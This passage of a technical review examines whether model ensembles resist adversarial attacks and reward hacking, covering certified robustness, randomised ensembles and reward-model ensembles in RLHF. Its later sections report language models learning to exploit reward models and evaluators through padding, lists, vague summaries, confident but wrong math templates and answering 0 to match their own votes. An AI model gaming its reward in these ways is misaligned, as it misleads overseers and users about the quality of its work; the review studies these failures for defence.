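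The first version of this re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero because of the bug mentioned earlier. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) explains that each of up to 20 rounds measured the permitted change from the previous round's output instead of from the original picture, so the total change could reach 160/255. With the limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence that uses all 54 layers. That is better than 13.8% but less than half of the original claim.

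Fort also questions whether every successful attack is a real failure. At a lecture, he showed two altered pictures, a house that the model labelled a road and a sea that it labelled a mountain, and the audience chose from a short list of possible answers. Most people agreed with the model. If a perturbation changes what people see, the model's answer is arguably reasonable, and the standard perturbation budget may be too large for such small pictures. But two chosen examples can't show how common this is, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations had any recognisable meaning.

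### Different kinds of model

Researchers who build intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic, often combine different kinds of model. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) compared 15 models on 6.3 million traffic records, then built ensembles from nine that did well on ordinary data. The attacker used eight methods to alter malicious records so that they looked normal, always optimising against one neural network and relying on the altered records to fool the other models too.

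On a test set that mixed ordinary and altered records, the ensembles had an average balanced accuracy of 0.87. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of malicious records caught and the share of normal ones passed. The best single model, a set of decision trees called LGBM, scored 0.91, and a small neural network scored 0.89. All 15 single models averaged 0.79, but the nine used in the ensembles averaged 0.85. The ensembles therefore scored about two points higher than their typical member and four points lower than the best single model.

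The average also combines attacks with very different success rates. Two gradient methods, PGD and FGSM, got 98% and 95% of their altered records past the ensembles, while two others got only 13% and 9% past. A real attacker would choose one of the first two. Seven of the nine models are built from decision trees, so the ensemble was less varied than their names suggest. The attacker's substitute was also a type of network that the ensemble included, which probably made transfer easier. But the attacker never optimised against the ensemble as a whole, so these results probably overstate how well it would resist an adaptive attack.

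Adversarial training helped far more than combining different models. An ensemble made only of LGBM models, trained on records altered by the same eight methods, let through just 3% of altered records and had a balanced accuracy of 0.98. Since all its members were of one kind, the improvement owes little to variety. The test was also easy for this ensemble because the altered records came from the same substitute network as those in its training data. A separate classifier identified which of the eight methods had produced a record 97% of the time, so the attacks leave distinctive traces that a model can learn. An attacker who used a new method, or optimised against the trained ensemble directly, might leave different traces.

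## Can certificates or random choice of members protect an ensemble?

A defence that survives every known attack may still fail against the next one, as several ensembles did when researchers attacked them again. A robustness certificate removes this doubt for one input at a time. It is a proof that no input within a given distance changes the classifier's decision. For a classifier $F$, an input $x$ and a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, it states that

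$$F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le \varepsilon.$$

The proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, and attackers who know everything about the model.

For a linear classifier, the certified distance is the distance to the decision boundary. For a neural network, one common method calculates a region that contains every output the allowed inputs could produce. If the whole region gives the right label, no attack using those inputs can succeed. But the region also includes outputs that no allowed input can produce, so the method can't certify some safe inputs. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are correctly classified and certified, is therefore a lower limit on robustness, while accuracy under attack is an upper limit.

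### Certifying the members together

*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) extends certificates from single networks to ensembles. One of its aggregation rules outputs a label only if all members agree and otherwise rejects the input, so the attacker needs a single input to which every member gives the same wrong label.

The simplest method is to certify each member separately. If one member has a certificate for an input, the attacker can't fool them all. But the ensemble can be safe even if no member has a certificate, because the changes that fool one member may not fool another. For example, if two linear members each have a margin of 1 and their gradients are at right angles, separate certificates stop at a distance of 1, but fooling both members takes a change of at least 1.41.

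Jonas and Evans instead certify the average of the members' scores, which they can treat as the output of one large network. If every member gave its highest score to the same wrong label, that label would also have the highest average score. A certificate for the average therefore also rules out all members choosing the same wrong label.

The test used handwritten digits, and each pixel value could change by at most 0.1. Each member learned to resist changes to particular digits, such as the even ones.

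| | Certified separately | Certified through the average | Unaltered pictures rejected for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network trained on all digits | 72.7% | – | – |
| Two members | 77.3% | 78.1% | 6.0% |
| Five members | 84.1% | 85.3% | 8.1% |
| Ten members | 85.4% | 85.6% | 9.7% |

Joint certification added at most 1.2 percentage points here, probably because the members are trained on different digits. In the ensemble of ten, the member trained on threes has certificates for 84.2% of threes but only 8.5% of all pictures. For most pictures, one specialist provides nearly all the protection. Separate certificates were almost useless for a majority vote of five, because the vote needs three robust members and only one was trained on each digit.

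Another pair shows that these methods can miss safe pictures. One member was trained to resist changes that would make it output a wrong odd digit, and the other to resist changes that would make it output a wrong even digit. If both resist such changes to a picture, they can't agree on a wrong label. The first member was certified to do this for 86.5% of pictures. If the second matched that rate, at least 73% of pictures would be safe from a unanimous mistake, but Jonas and Evans could certify only 35.6%.

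They did not compare their specialists with an equally large ensemble of ordinary robust networks, so the gain over one network may come partly from size. *Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) controlled for size, but measured accuracy under attack instead of certifying it. It used CIFAR-10, limited the change to each colour value to 8/255, and ran the attack for 500 steps.

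| | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary networks | 2% |
| One adversarially trained network | 44% |
| One adversarially trained network, about twice as large | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained as one model | 52% |

Combining two robust networks was no better than enlarging one. Training the pair against attacks on both together added another five points. In a similar ensemble of four, the members individually kept 24% to 44% accuracy, while the ensemble kept about 49%. Joint training therefore seems to have made the members complement each other, unless a stronger attack would close the gap.

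### Randomised smoothing

The methods Jonas and Evans used are too slow for large networks. Randomised smoothing works with a network of any size because it only needs the network's predictions for noisy copies of the input.

1. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times, classify each noisy copy, and take the most common label.
2. Classify a fresh set of noisy copies and calculate a lower confidence limit, $p$, on the probability of that label.
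3. If $p$ is above one half, output the label with the certified radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Otherwise give no answer.

The certificate applies to the label the network gives most often to noisy copies of the input, not to its label for the original input. It works because a small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new distributions mostly overlap, so the share of copies with a given label can't change much. The certificate depends on a random sample, so it holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%.

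An ensemble can replace the network in this procedure. Suppose a network is right on 90% of noisy copies when $\sigma = 0.5$. Ignoring sampling error, its radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If three such networks err independently, their majority vote is right on 97.2% of the copies, which raises the radius to 0.96. If they always err together, the radius stays at 0.64.

Diversity on random inputs therefore helps against an attacker here, unlike in most of the earlier examples. Smoothing turns an average over random noise into a worst-case guarantee, but only within a limited distance of the input.

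### CEAR

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) combines smoothing with an ensemble of five networks trained to differ. Each network learns from another network's predicted probabilities, softened to a different degree for each member. The training images also contain noise whose standard deviation varies randomly by up to 50% in either direction.

The ensemble combines its members' probabilities using either a weighted average, which favours members with higher certified accuracy on separate data, or the geometric median. The geometric median is the set of probabilities with the smallest total distance to the members' outputs, and it limits the influence of one extreme member.

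Sadig and colleagues compared CEAR with a single smoothed network and with SWEEN, an earlier weighted ensemble. They used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of photographs with many more classes than the other two. They also tested CEAR without the varied noise. The table gives certified accuracy for four of their settings.

| | Digits, $\sigma = 0.5$, radius 1.5 | CIFAR-10, $\sigma = 0.25$, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, $\sigma = 1$, radius 1 | TinyImageNet, $\sigma = 0.125$, radius 0.3 |
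|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 39% | 37% | 11% | 13% |
| SWEEN | 50% | 46% | 16% | 18% |
| CEAR, weighted, fixed noise | 51% | 47% | 15% | 24% |
| CEAR, weighted, varied noise | 58% | 49% | 20% | 26% |
| CEAR, median, fixed noise | 55% | 51% | 16% | 25% |
| CEAR, median, varied noise | 44% | 45% | 18% | 25% |

In three of the four settings, SWEEN already provided more than half of the gain over a single network. Varying the noise, CEAR's main source of deliberate diversity, raised certified accuracy by 2 to 7 points with the weighted average. With the median, the effect of varying the noise ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 2. At small radii, varying the noise sometimes lowered accuracy with the weighted average too, for example from 92% to 87% on digits with $\sigma = 0.5$ and a radius of 0.5.

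Deliberate diversity therefore accounts for a few points at most, and only under one of the two voting rules. The comparison doesn't fully isolate diversity, because the fixed-noise members still learn from differently softened probabilities. SWEEN's gain also requires some difference between its members, since five identical networks would do no better than one.

The certified distances are small. A radius of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each colour value by about 2.3 steps out of 255. The radius must be at least 1.74 to cover every change allowed by the usual limit of 8/255 per colour value. At a radius of 1.75, CEAR's best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. More noise allows larger radii but makes the picture harder to recognise. With a noise level of $\sigma = 1$, the best version classified only 47% of pictures correctly at a radius of zero.

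Sadig and colleagues also tested CEAR with standard attacks. On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 0.03 per colour value, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time against CEAR and 60% against SWEEN. Each attack targeted one member at a time, so these figures measure only how well attacks on a single member transfer to the ensemble.

### Drawing one member at random

A randomised ensemble uses only one member for each query, chosen at random. It costs no more to run than a single network of the same size, and the attacker can't know which member will answer. If it draws member $f_i$ with probability $\alpha_i$, its expected accuracy on an altered input $x'$ with correct label $y$ is

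$$A(x') = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathbf{1}[f_i(x') = y],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argue that choosing between classifiers at random can beat any fixed classifier. They start with a classifier $h_1$, find the best attack on it, and train a second classifier, $h_2$, to classify the attacked inputs correctly. If an ensemble picks one of the two at random, an attack on either can still succeed, but only some of the time.

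In one illustration, an attacker can fool an ordinary classifier on 8 points. Adversarial training prevents 5 of these attacks but makes 4 new ones possible, which leaves 7. Under an equal mixture of the two classifiers, 2 of the original attacks always work, while the other 6 and 3 new ones work half the time. The expected number of successes is 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

Their proof assumes that the attacker doesn't randomise and incurs a penalty for altering inputs. In one version the penalty is a fixed $\lambda$ per altered input, on a scale where fooling the classifier for certain is worth 1. The proof requires the probability of drawing $h_2$ to be below $\lambda$, so fooling $h_2$ alone gains the attacker less than the penalty. An attacker who faces no penalty doesn't have this reason to avoid attacking $h_2$.

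Pinot and colleagues also tested the idea on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained one network, trained a second on images altered to fool the first, and used the second for 20% of queries. With perturbations limited to 8/255, the pair had 55% accuracy under attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

### Attacking the expected accuracy

That test used gradients to raise the members' expected loss. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that this attack can miss inputs that lower the expected accuracy.

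Suppose an ensemble draws one of two linear members, A and B, with equal probability. Both have a margin of 1, their gradients are at right angles, and the perturbation budget is 1.2. Fooling both takes a perturbation of size 1.41, so the attacker can fool at most one. The table compares two ways of using the whole budget, with cross-entropy as the loss.

| Change to the input | Margin of A | Margin of B | Expected loss | Expected accuracy |
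|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 100% |
| 1.2, halfway between the two directions | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 100% |
| 1.2, directly against A | −0.2 | 1 | 0.56 | 50% |

An attacker who maximises expected loss chooses the second row and fools neither member, while one who minimises expected accuracy chooses the third and succeeds half the time. More steps or better starting points wouldn't help the first attacker, because the search already finds the highest possible loss. If the ensemble averaged its members' scores instead of picking one member at random, no change within this budget would fool it, so random choice makes this pair weaker than averaging would.

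Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, goes through the members in order, starting with the one most likely to be drawn. For each member, it estimates the nearest decision boundary and moves the input towards it, keeping the move only if the expected accuracy does not rise. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for linear two-class members that all classify the original input correctly, ARC will make at least one of them err if any allowed change can.

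They then retested Pinot and colleagues' method. On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-20 networks and a perturbation limit of 8/255, a single adversarially trained network kept 45.7% accuracy. The randomised pair kept 61.1% under the expected-loss attack but only 40.7% under ARC. ARC also lowered the single network's accuracy to 42.4%, so the fairer comparison is between 42.4% and 40.7%. The pair's advantage disappeared for all five network designs tested on CIFAR-10 and on three other data sets. Under ARC, the best policy was to use the first network every time.

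Random choice among three DVERGE members, which are trained to resist attacks on one another, also did much worse under ARC, with expected accuracy falling from 43.4% to 14.9% at the same limit.

These failures don't rule out random choice in general. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives conditions under which it helps and proposes a training method, BARRE, that meets them. It reports good results against strong attacks, but also a clear gap between the robustness achieved and the theoretical limit.

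Expected accuracy also covers only a single attempt by the attacker. In the two-member example, an attacker who can submit the same altered input five times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If an attacker can fool a member that is drawn for 10% of queries, the chance of success within 20 attempts is still 88%. An attacker with unlimited attempts needs to fool only the weakest member of a randomised ensemble.

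### Rewording and secrecy

A certificate covers only inputs within a certain distance of the original, under a chosen measure of distance. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel barely matters to a person, but it can change many colour values and push the picture outside the certified radius. The problem is worse for text, because a certificate might cover every way of replacing two words in a prompt, but a jailbreak can reword the whole prompt.

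An attacker can get around random choice without predicting each draw if they know the members and roughly how often the ensemble uses them. They can submit the same input repeatedly to see how often the answers vary, and can train substitute models on those answers, as Mahmood and colleagues did with other defences.

An attacker may succeed without any queries by transferring inputs optimised against other networks. Grefenstette and colleagues optimised images against two separately trained networks and tested them on ensembles that the attack had not used. Ordinary ensembles of two and four members kept only 22% to 26% accuracy. Adversarially trained ensembles of the same sizes kept 83% to 86%, although their parameters were no more secret.

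## Do ensembles of reward models stop exploitation of the reward?

Training a language model against a reward model is in effect an unintended attack on the reward model. An ensemble of reward models should limit the damage if its members rarely overrate the same answers.

### Two ways to search for a high score

In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward score. The model doesn't change, and each answer is sampled independently, so earlier scores don't guide later answers. Reinforcement learning scores a batch of answers, adjusts the model's parameters to make the higher-scoring ones more likely, and repeats, so each batch builds on the last. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

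Researchers measure how far either method has moved from the original model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the optimised system gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the original model's probability. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-$n$ it is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which grows slowly, from 1.8 for 16 answers to 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

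Measuring true quality would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

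With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors offset it. Their values differ between the two methods. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

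Larger proxy reward models and more training data reduced over-optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on the KL divergence, the usual safeguard, acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Staying close to the original model isn't always safe either. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove that several standard ways of training on a fixed set of preferences can fail in an example with only three options. A bad option appears in the data once, wins that comparison by chance, and ends up with far too much weight. Ensemble members trained on the same comparisons all learn from the same misleading label.

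### Three rules for combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores of an ensemble of $k$ reward models. Let $r_i$ be member $i$'s score for an answer and $\bar r$ the average of the members' scores.

| Rule | Reward |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i$ |
| Lowest score | $\min_i r_i$ |
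| Variance-penalised | $\bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2$ |

The lowest-score and variance-penalised rules are conservative because they lower the reward when members disagree. The variance-penalised rule subtracts $\lambda$ times the ambiguity term in Krogh and Vedelsby's decomposition. The next table applies the rules to three invented answers, with five members and $\lambda = 0.5$.

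| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Lowest score | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Bad, but fools one member | 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 | 1.20 | 0 | −1.68 |
| Bad, but fools all five | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The mean gives a higher reward to the answer that fools one member than to the sound answer. Both conservative rules reverse this ranking, but all three rules give the highest reward to the answer that fools every member.

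The lowest-score rule also needs the members to use the same scale, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. The training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. A member could add 3 to every score for one prompt without changing its loss, and its score for that prompt would rarely be the lowest. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) address this by adding a small penalty to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero.

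### A model with a shared error

A simple model shows how much averaging can achieve. Suppose member $i$ scores an answer as

$$S_i = Q + C + E_i,$$

where $Q$ is the answer's true quality, $C$ is an error common to all the members and $E_i$ is member $i$'s own error. Let these be independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Averaging $k$ members shrinks the variance of the own errors to $0.5/k$ but leaves the common error as it was. The share of the averaged score's variance that comes from error is

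$$\frac{0.5+0.5/k}{1.5+0.5/k}.$$

This is 50% with one member and 37.5% with five, and it never falls below 33%. The correlation between two members' errors is 0.5. By the earlier formula for the effective number of judges, five members are therefore equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and no ensemble of this kind can be equivalent to more than two.

Gao and colleagues prove that when quality and error are independent and normally distributed, a high score divides between them in proportion to their variances. The best of 1,000 answers scores, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The table shows how much of that score comes from quality and how much from error.

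| Members | True quality | Common error | Own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.29 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 2.56 | 1.28 | 0.26 |
| Unlimited | 2.65 | 1.32 | 0 |

With a perfect reward model, the search would find an answer with a quality of 3.24, compared with 2.29 for a single ensemble member. Even an unlimited ensemble closes only about 37% of that gap. The error that all members share also grows slightly in the winning answer as members are added, because individual members' own errors have less influence on which answer wins.

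The conservative rules do worse than the mean in this model. The lowest of five scores is a noisier measure than their average and has an error share of 42%. Subtracting the variance of the scores only adds noise, because the spread of the members' scores is unrelated to their average error when the errors are normally distributed with equal variance. Conservative rules can help if the members' own errors are much larger on some answers than on others, because wide disagreement is then a sign that the ensemble's score is unreliable.

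There is some evidence that disagreement between reward models indicates low quality in answers optimised to cause it. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared the disagreement between two reward models with the score from a gold model. The correlation was only −0.05 on ordinary answers, but −0.70 on answers produced by a search for disagreement. They conclude that penalising disagreement throughout training may add noise.

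The model is too optimistic in one respect. True quality in it keeps rising with the score, though more slowly, whereas Gao and colleagues observed true quality fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. If every member of the ensemble learns this rule, their shared error grows with answer length, and averaging doesn't reduce it.

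### Large gains with synthetic labels

Coste and colleagues used a setup like Gao and colleagues', with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five much smaller reward models. The members of each ensemble had the same training data and differed only in their fine-tuning seed, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples. Because human annotators often disagree, the researchers also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped.

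With best-of-$n$ and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles' final gold score was higher than a single reward model's by up to about 30% when labels were clean and by about 75% when they were noisy. The gold score began to fall as $n$ grew only when the ensemble used the mean score and the labels were noisy. It never did so under the lowest-score or variance-penalised rule.

In reinforcement learning, a harder test, the conservative rules delayed and reduced over-optimisation, but didn't prevent it without a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the language model then improved considerably less. Most of the benefit came from the first four ensemble members, and a fifth added little.

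Coste and colleagues also measured how much the members disagreed during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels and the mean rule, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold, as expected if training was finding answers that only some members overrated. Under the variance penalty, it grew by about 20%. This supports their explanation that the penalty stops training from exploiting individual members, but it doesn't show whether answers that all the members overrated became more common.

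### Different pretraining, same exploits

Developers first pretrain a language model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it for a task such as scoring answers. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether ensemble members would share fewer errors if they differed from pretraining onwards, rather than only in fine-tuning. They pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds, which also gave each model a different sample of text, and fine-tuned each one five times on human preferences. They did this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a dialogue, and writing factually accurate news summaries.

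All 25 reward models for a given task and size were about equally accurate on held-out data, but they differed under optimisation. For the largest models on the Reddit task, using one member to choose the best of 64 summaries raised that member's score by 2.21 points. On average, 89% of that gain also appeared in the scores of members with the same pretraining, and 76% in the scores of members with different pretraining. The shared-error model predicts 75% for the latter figure, since 1.5 of each member's total variance of 2 is common to all members. This doesn't confirm the model's other numbers, because the members may agree on the gain due to real quality or a common error.

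More varied members also made better ensembles. The table shows, for the mean rule and the largest members, how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen answer to one from the original language model.

| | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Helpful replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five members, different fine-tuning | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five members, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

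In the shared-error model, pretraining the members differently turns some of their common error into each member's own error, which averaging can reduce. If half of the common variance became members' own variance, the error share with five members would fall from 37.5% to 28.6%.

Reinforcement learning still over-optimised some ensembles. The next table shows the larger reward model's average score for helpful replies after training against the smallest reward models, again with the mean rule. A lower KL penalty lets training move further from the original language model.

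| Weight of KL penalty | Single reward model | Different fine-tuning | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Giving the members different pretraining delayed the fall and made it much smaller, but the score still dropped from 1.75 to 1.22 with the weakest penalty. Ensembles of larger members with different pretraining showed no such drop. However, the judge had trained on the same preferences as the ensemble, so it may have shared their errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model as the judge, they saw more exploitation, and win rates fell as training moved the model further from its starting point.

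They then looked for features of the answers that training had changed dramatically, and found five that the ensemble didn't prevent:

- *Lists.* About 8% of the helpful replies in the preference data contained lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training against the ensemble, about half did.
- *Length.* Reddit summaries doubled in length. In the preference data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.
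- *Copying.* The text that a Reddit summary shared with the original post also doubled in length.
- *Brevity.* News summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter, and a shorter summary has less in it that can be wrong.
- *Vagueness.* The same summaries left out numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

The members gave high scores to all of these features, so their disagreement gave little warning. Lists were a partial exception. Training against three of the five members individually raised the share of replies with lists to about half, and so did training against the ensemble's mean score. An ensemble can therefore pass on a preference that is strong in only some of its members. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree usefully near their training examples but extrapolate in the same wrong direction further away.

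### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

The two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions. Both found that ensembles beat single reward models, and Coste and colleagues also saw over-optimisation under reinforcement learning until they added a KL penalty. The studies disagree on whether ensembles can eliminate over-optimisation, and several design choices help explain why.

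| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of preferences | A gold reward model | People |
| Differences between members | Fine-tuning seed | Fine-tuning seed, or pretraining seed as well |
| Judge of quality | The same gold model | A larger model trained on the same preferences, and a separate language model |
| Largest best-of-$n$ search | 12,500 answers | 64 answers |
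| Reinforcement learning | Scores tracked during a run | A full run for each KL penalty |

The source of the preferences probably matters most. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the gold model's scores define the truth, so if the gold model overrates long answers, a language model that learns to ramble counts as improved. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup also can't detect a mismatch between the labels and what people want. An ensemble can look fully effective in such a test even if its members share a bias with the gold model.

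The size of the search may explain why different rules did best in different studies. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the mean usually did as well as any other rule. On Reddit summaries, it beat taking the lowest score by 90.0% to 88.3% when the ensemble used the largest members with different pretraining. But they searched only mildly, choosing among 64 answers. Coste and colleagues searched much further, far enough for the mean to fail when the labels were noisy. A conservative rule such as taking the lowest score may do slightly worse under light optimisation, but a developer who optimises heavily has more reason to accept that loss.

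### Language models as evaluators

One might expect ensemble members from different developers to share fewer errors than members with different random seeds. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. When the model in training acted as its own evaluator, its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost as fast as with the true answers.

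With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy dropped sharply. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer over and over and asserting without support that it was the only logical conclusion. Evaluators tend to agree with confident claims, so trial-and-error training reinforced them.

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators, namely the model in training and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy eventually fell in the same way. The model learned templates that most of the evaluators accepted, even though the solutions were wrong.

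This ensemble already gave extra weight to very low scores, because it averaged the logarithms of the probabilities. If three evaluators give a solution a 99% chance of being right and one gives it 0.1%, the combined score is 18%, compared with 74% for an ordinary average. That didn't prevent the collapse. However, this was only one combination of small models. One of them was the model being trained, and another, SmolLM, had already shown signs of exploitation when used alone.

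Giving the evaluator a few correct answers helped more than adding evaluators. Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer into the evaluator's prompt for a random share of the problems. When that share was 10%, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long run, and at 1% it declined only slightly. The model in training never saw these answers, so it could not tell which of its solutions would be checked against them. This approach requires some problems with trustworthy answers, which are easier to get in mathematics than for helpfulness.

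Votes among a model's own answers can fail even more completely. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model trained on science questions, with a reward for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. It learned to give 0 as the final answer to every question, which earned every attempt the full reward because they all agreed. In one case the model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then still answered 0.

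### Merging the members into one model

Running several reward models takes a lot of compute, and *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives this as a reason to look for measures of uncertainty that need less. Another method, WARM, averages the members' parameters, which leaves a single model to run. If each member's score were a linear function of the same features, averaging the parameters would give the same result as averaging the scores, and all of the error the members share would remain. Deep networks aren't linear, so the match is only approximate. Merging also removes the disagreement between members that a conservative rule needs.

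Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, merge parts of a single reward model instead. They make eight copies, called experts, of some of its layers. One expert processes every input, and a learned router sends each input to a few of the others. After training on preferences, they merge the experts into one ordinary model by taking a weighted average of their parameters, with 75% of the weight on the expert that processes every input.

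They compared the merged model with WARM and with four-member ensembles under all three of Coste and colleagues' rules. The merged model scored answers as fast as a single reward model, while the ensemble took four times as long. In reinforcement learning, the merged model's best versions generally led to higher gold scores than the alternatives. In direct comparisons, a language model trained against the best version beat one trained against the mean ensemble 22.0% of the time, lost 17.6% and tied on the rest, so the advantage was small. A language model trained against another version lost to the mean ensemble's more often than it won.

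Some exploitation remained, since the gold score still declined after its peak, although it stayed well above the level for an ordinary reward model. Fu and Xue's gold model was trained on the same preferences as the models it was used to evaluate, so their gold scores may also not reflect some shared errors. The reward models were also weak. Even the best merged version of the main model agreed with human preferences only 58% to 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

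### Training on disagreement

Instead of using disagreement to lower the reward, Bukharin and colleagues use it to find training examples. Their method, Adv-RM, works in rounds:

1. Train a language model to write answers that one reward model, the target, rates highly and a second one rates poorly.
2. Keep the answers that beat the target's average score for ordinary answers and cause unusually strong disagreement.
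3. Pair each with an ordinary answer, label the ordinary one as better, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data.
4. Train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again.

The attack in the first step succeeded more than 80% of the time against some of the best reward models then available, including one with 340 billion parameters. The models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle. After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer worked. Bukharin and colleagues report that reinforcement learning against the retrained models could run for three times as many steps before exploitation appeared.

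The search has a blind spot, however. It maximises $S_1 - \lambda S_2$, where $S_1$ is the target's score, $S_2$ is the second model's score and $\lambda$ is usually above 1. In the shared-error model this is

$$S_1-\lambda S_2 = (1-\lambda)(Q+C) + E_1 - \lambda E_2.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the common error cancels. With $\lambda$ above 1, the search penalises answers with a large common error, since both reward models overrate them. Adv-RM can therefore remove errors that the second model doesn't share, but it is unlikely to find an exploit that works on both. That its attack fails after two rounds is only weak evidence that no shared exploits remain.

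Disagreement can also guide which prompts to train on. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) sets out a protocol that selects the prompts on which several judges disagree most, then compares the result with control groups matched for answer length, initial reward and amount of training. The controls are needed because prompts that cause disagreement may also be harder or lead to longer answers. But the labels for the new training pairs come from the judges' average score, so any error that all the judges share enters the training data.

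Retraining a reward model on known exploits may only lead to new ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) collected the exploits that appeared during reinforcement learning and trained a new reward model to resist them. The new model was about as accurate as the original on test data. But when a language model was trained against it, the quality of the language model's output again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and most of the exploits were different from the first set. This experiment used a single reward model, but an ensemble whose members all learn from the same corrections could have the same problem.

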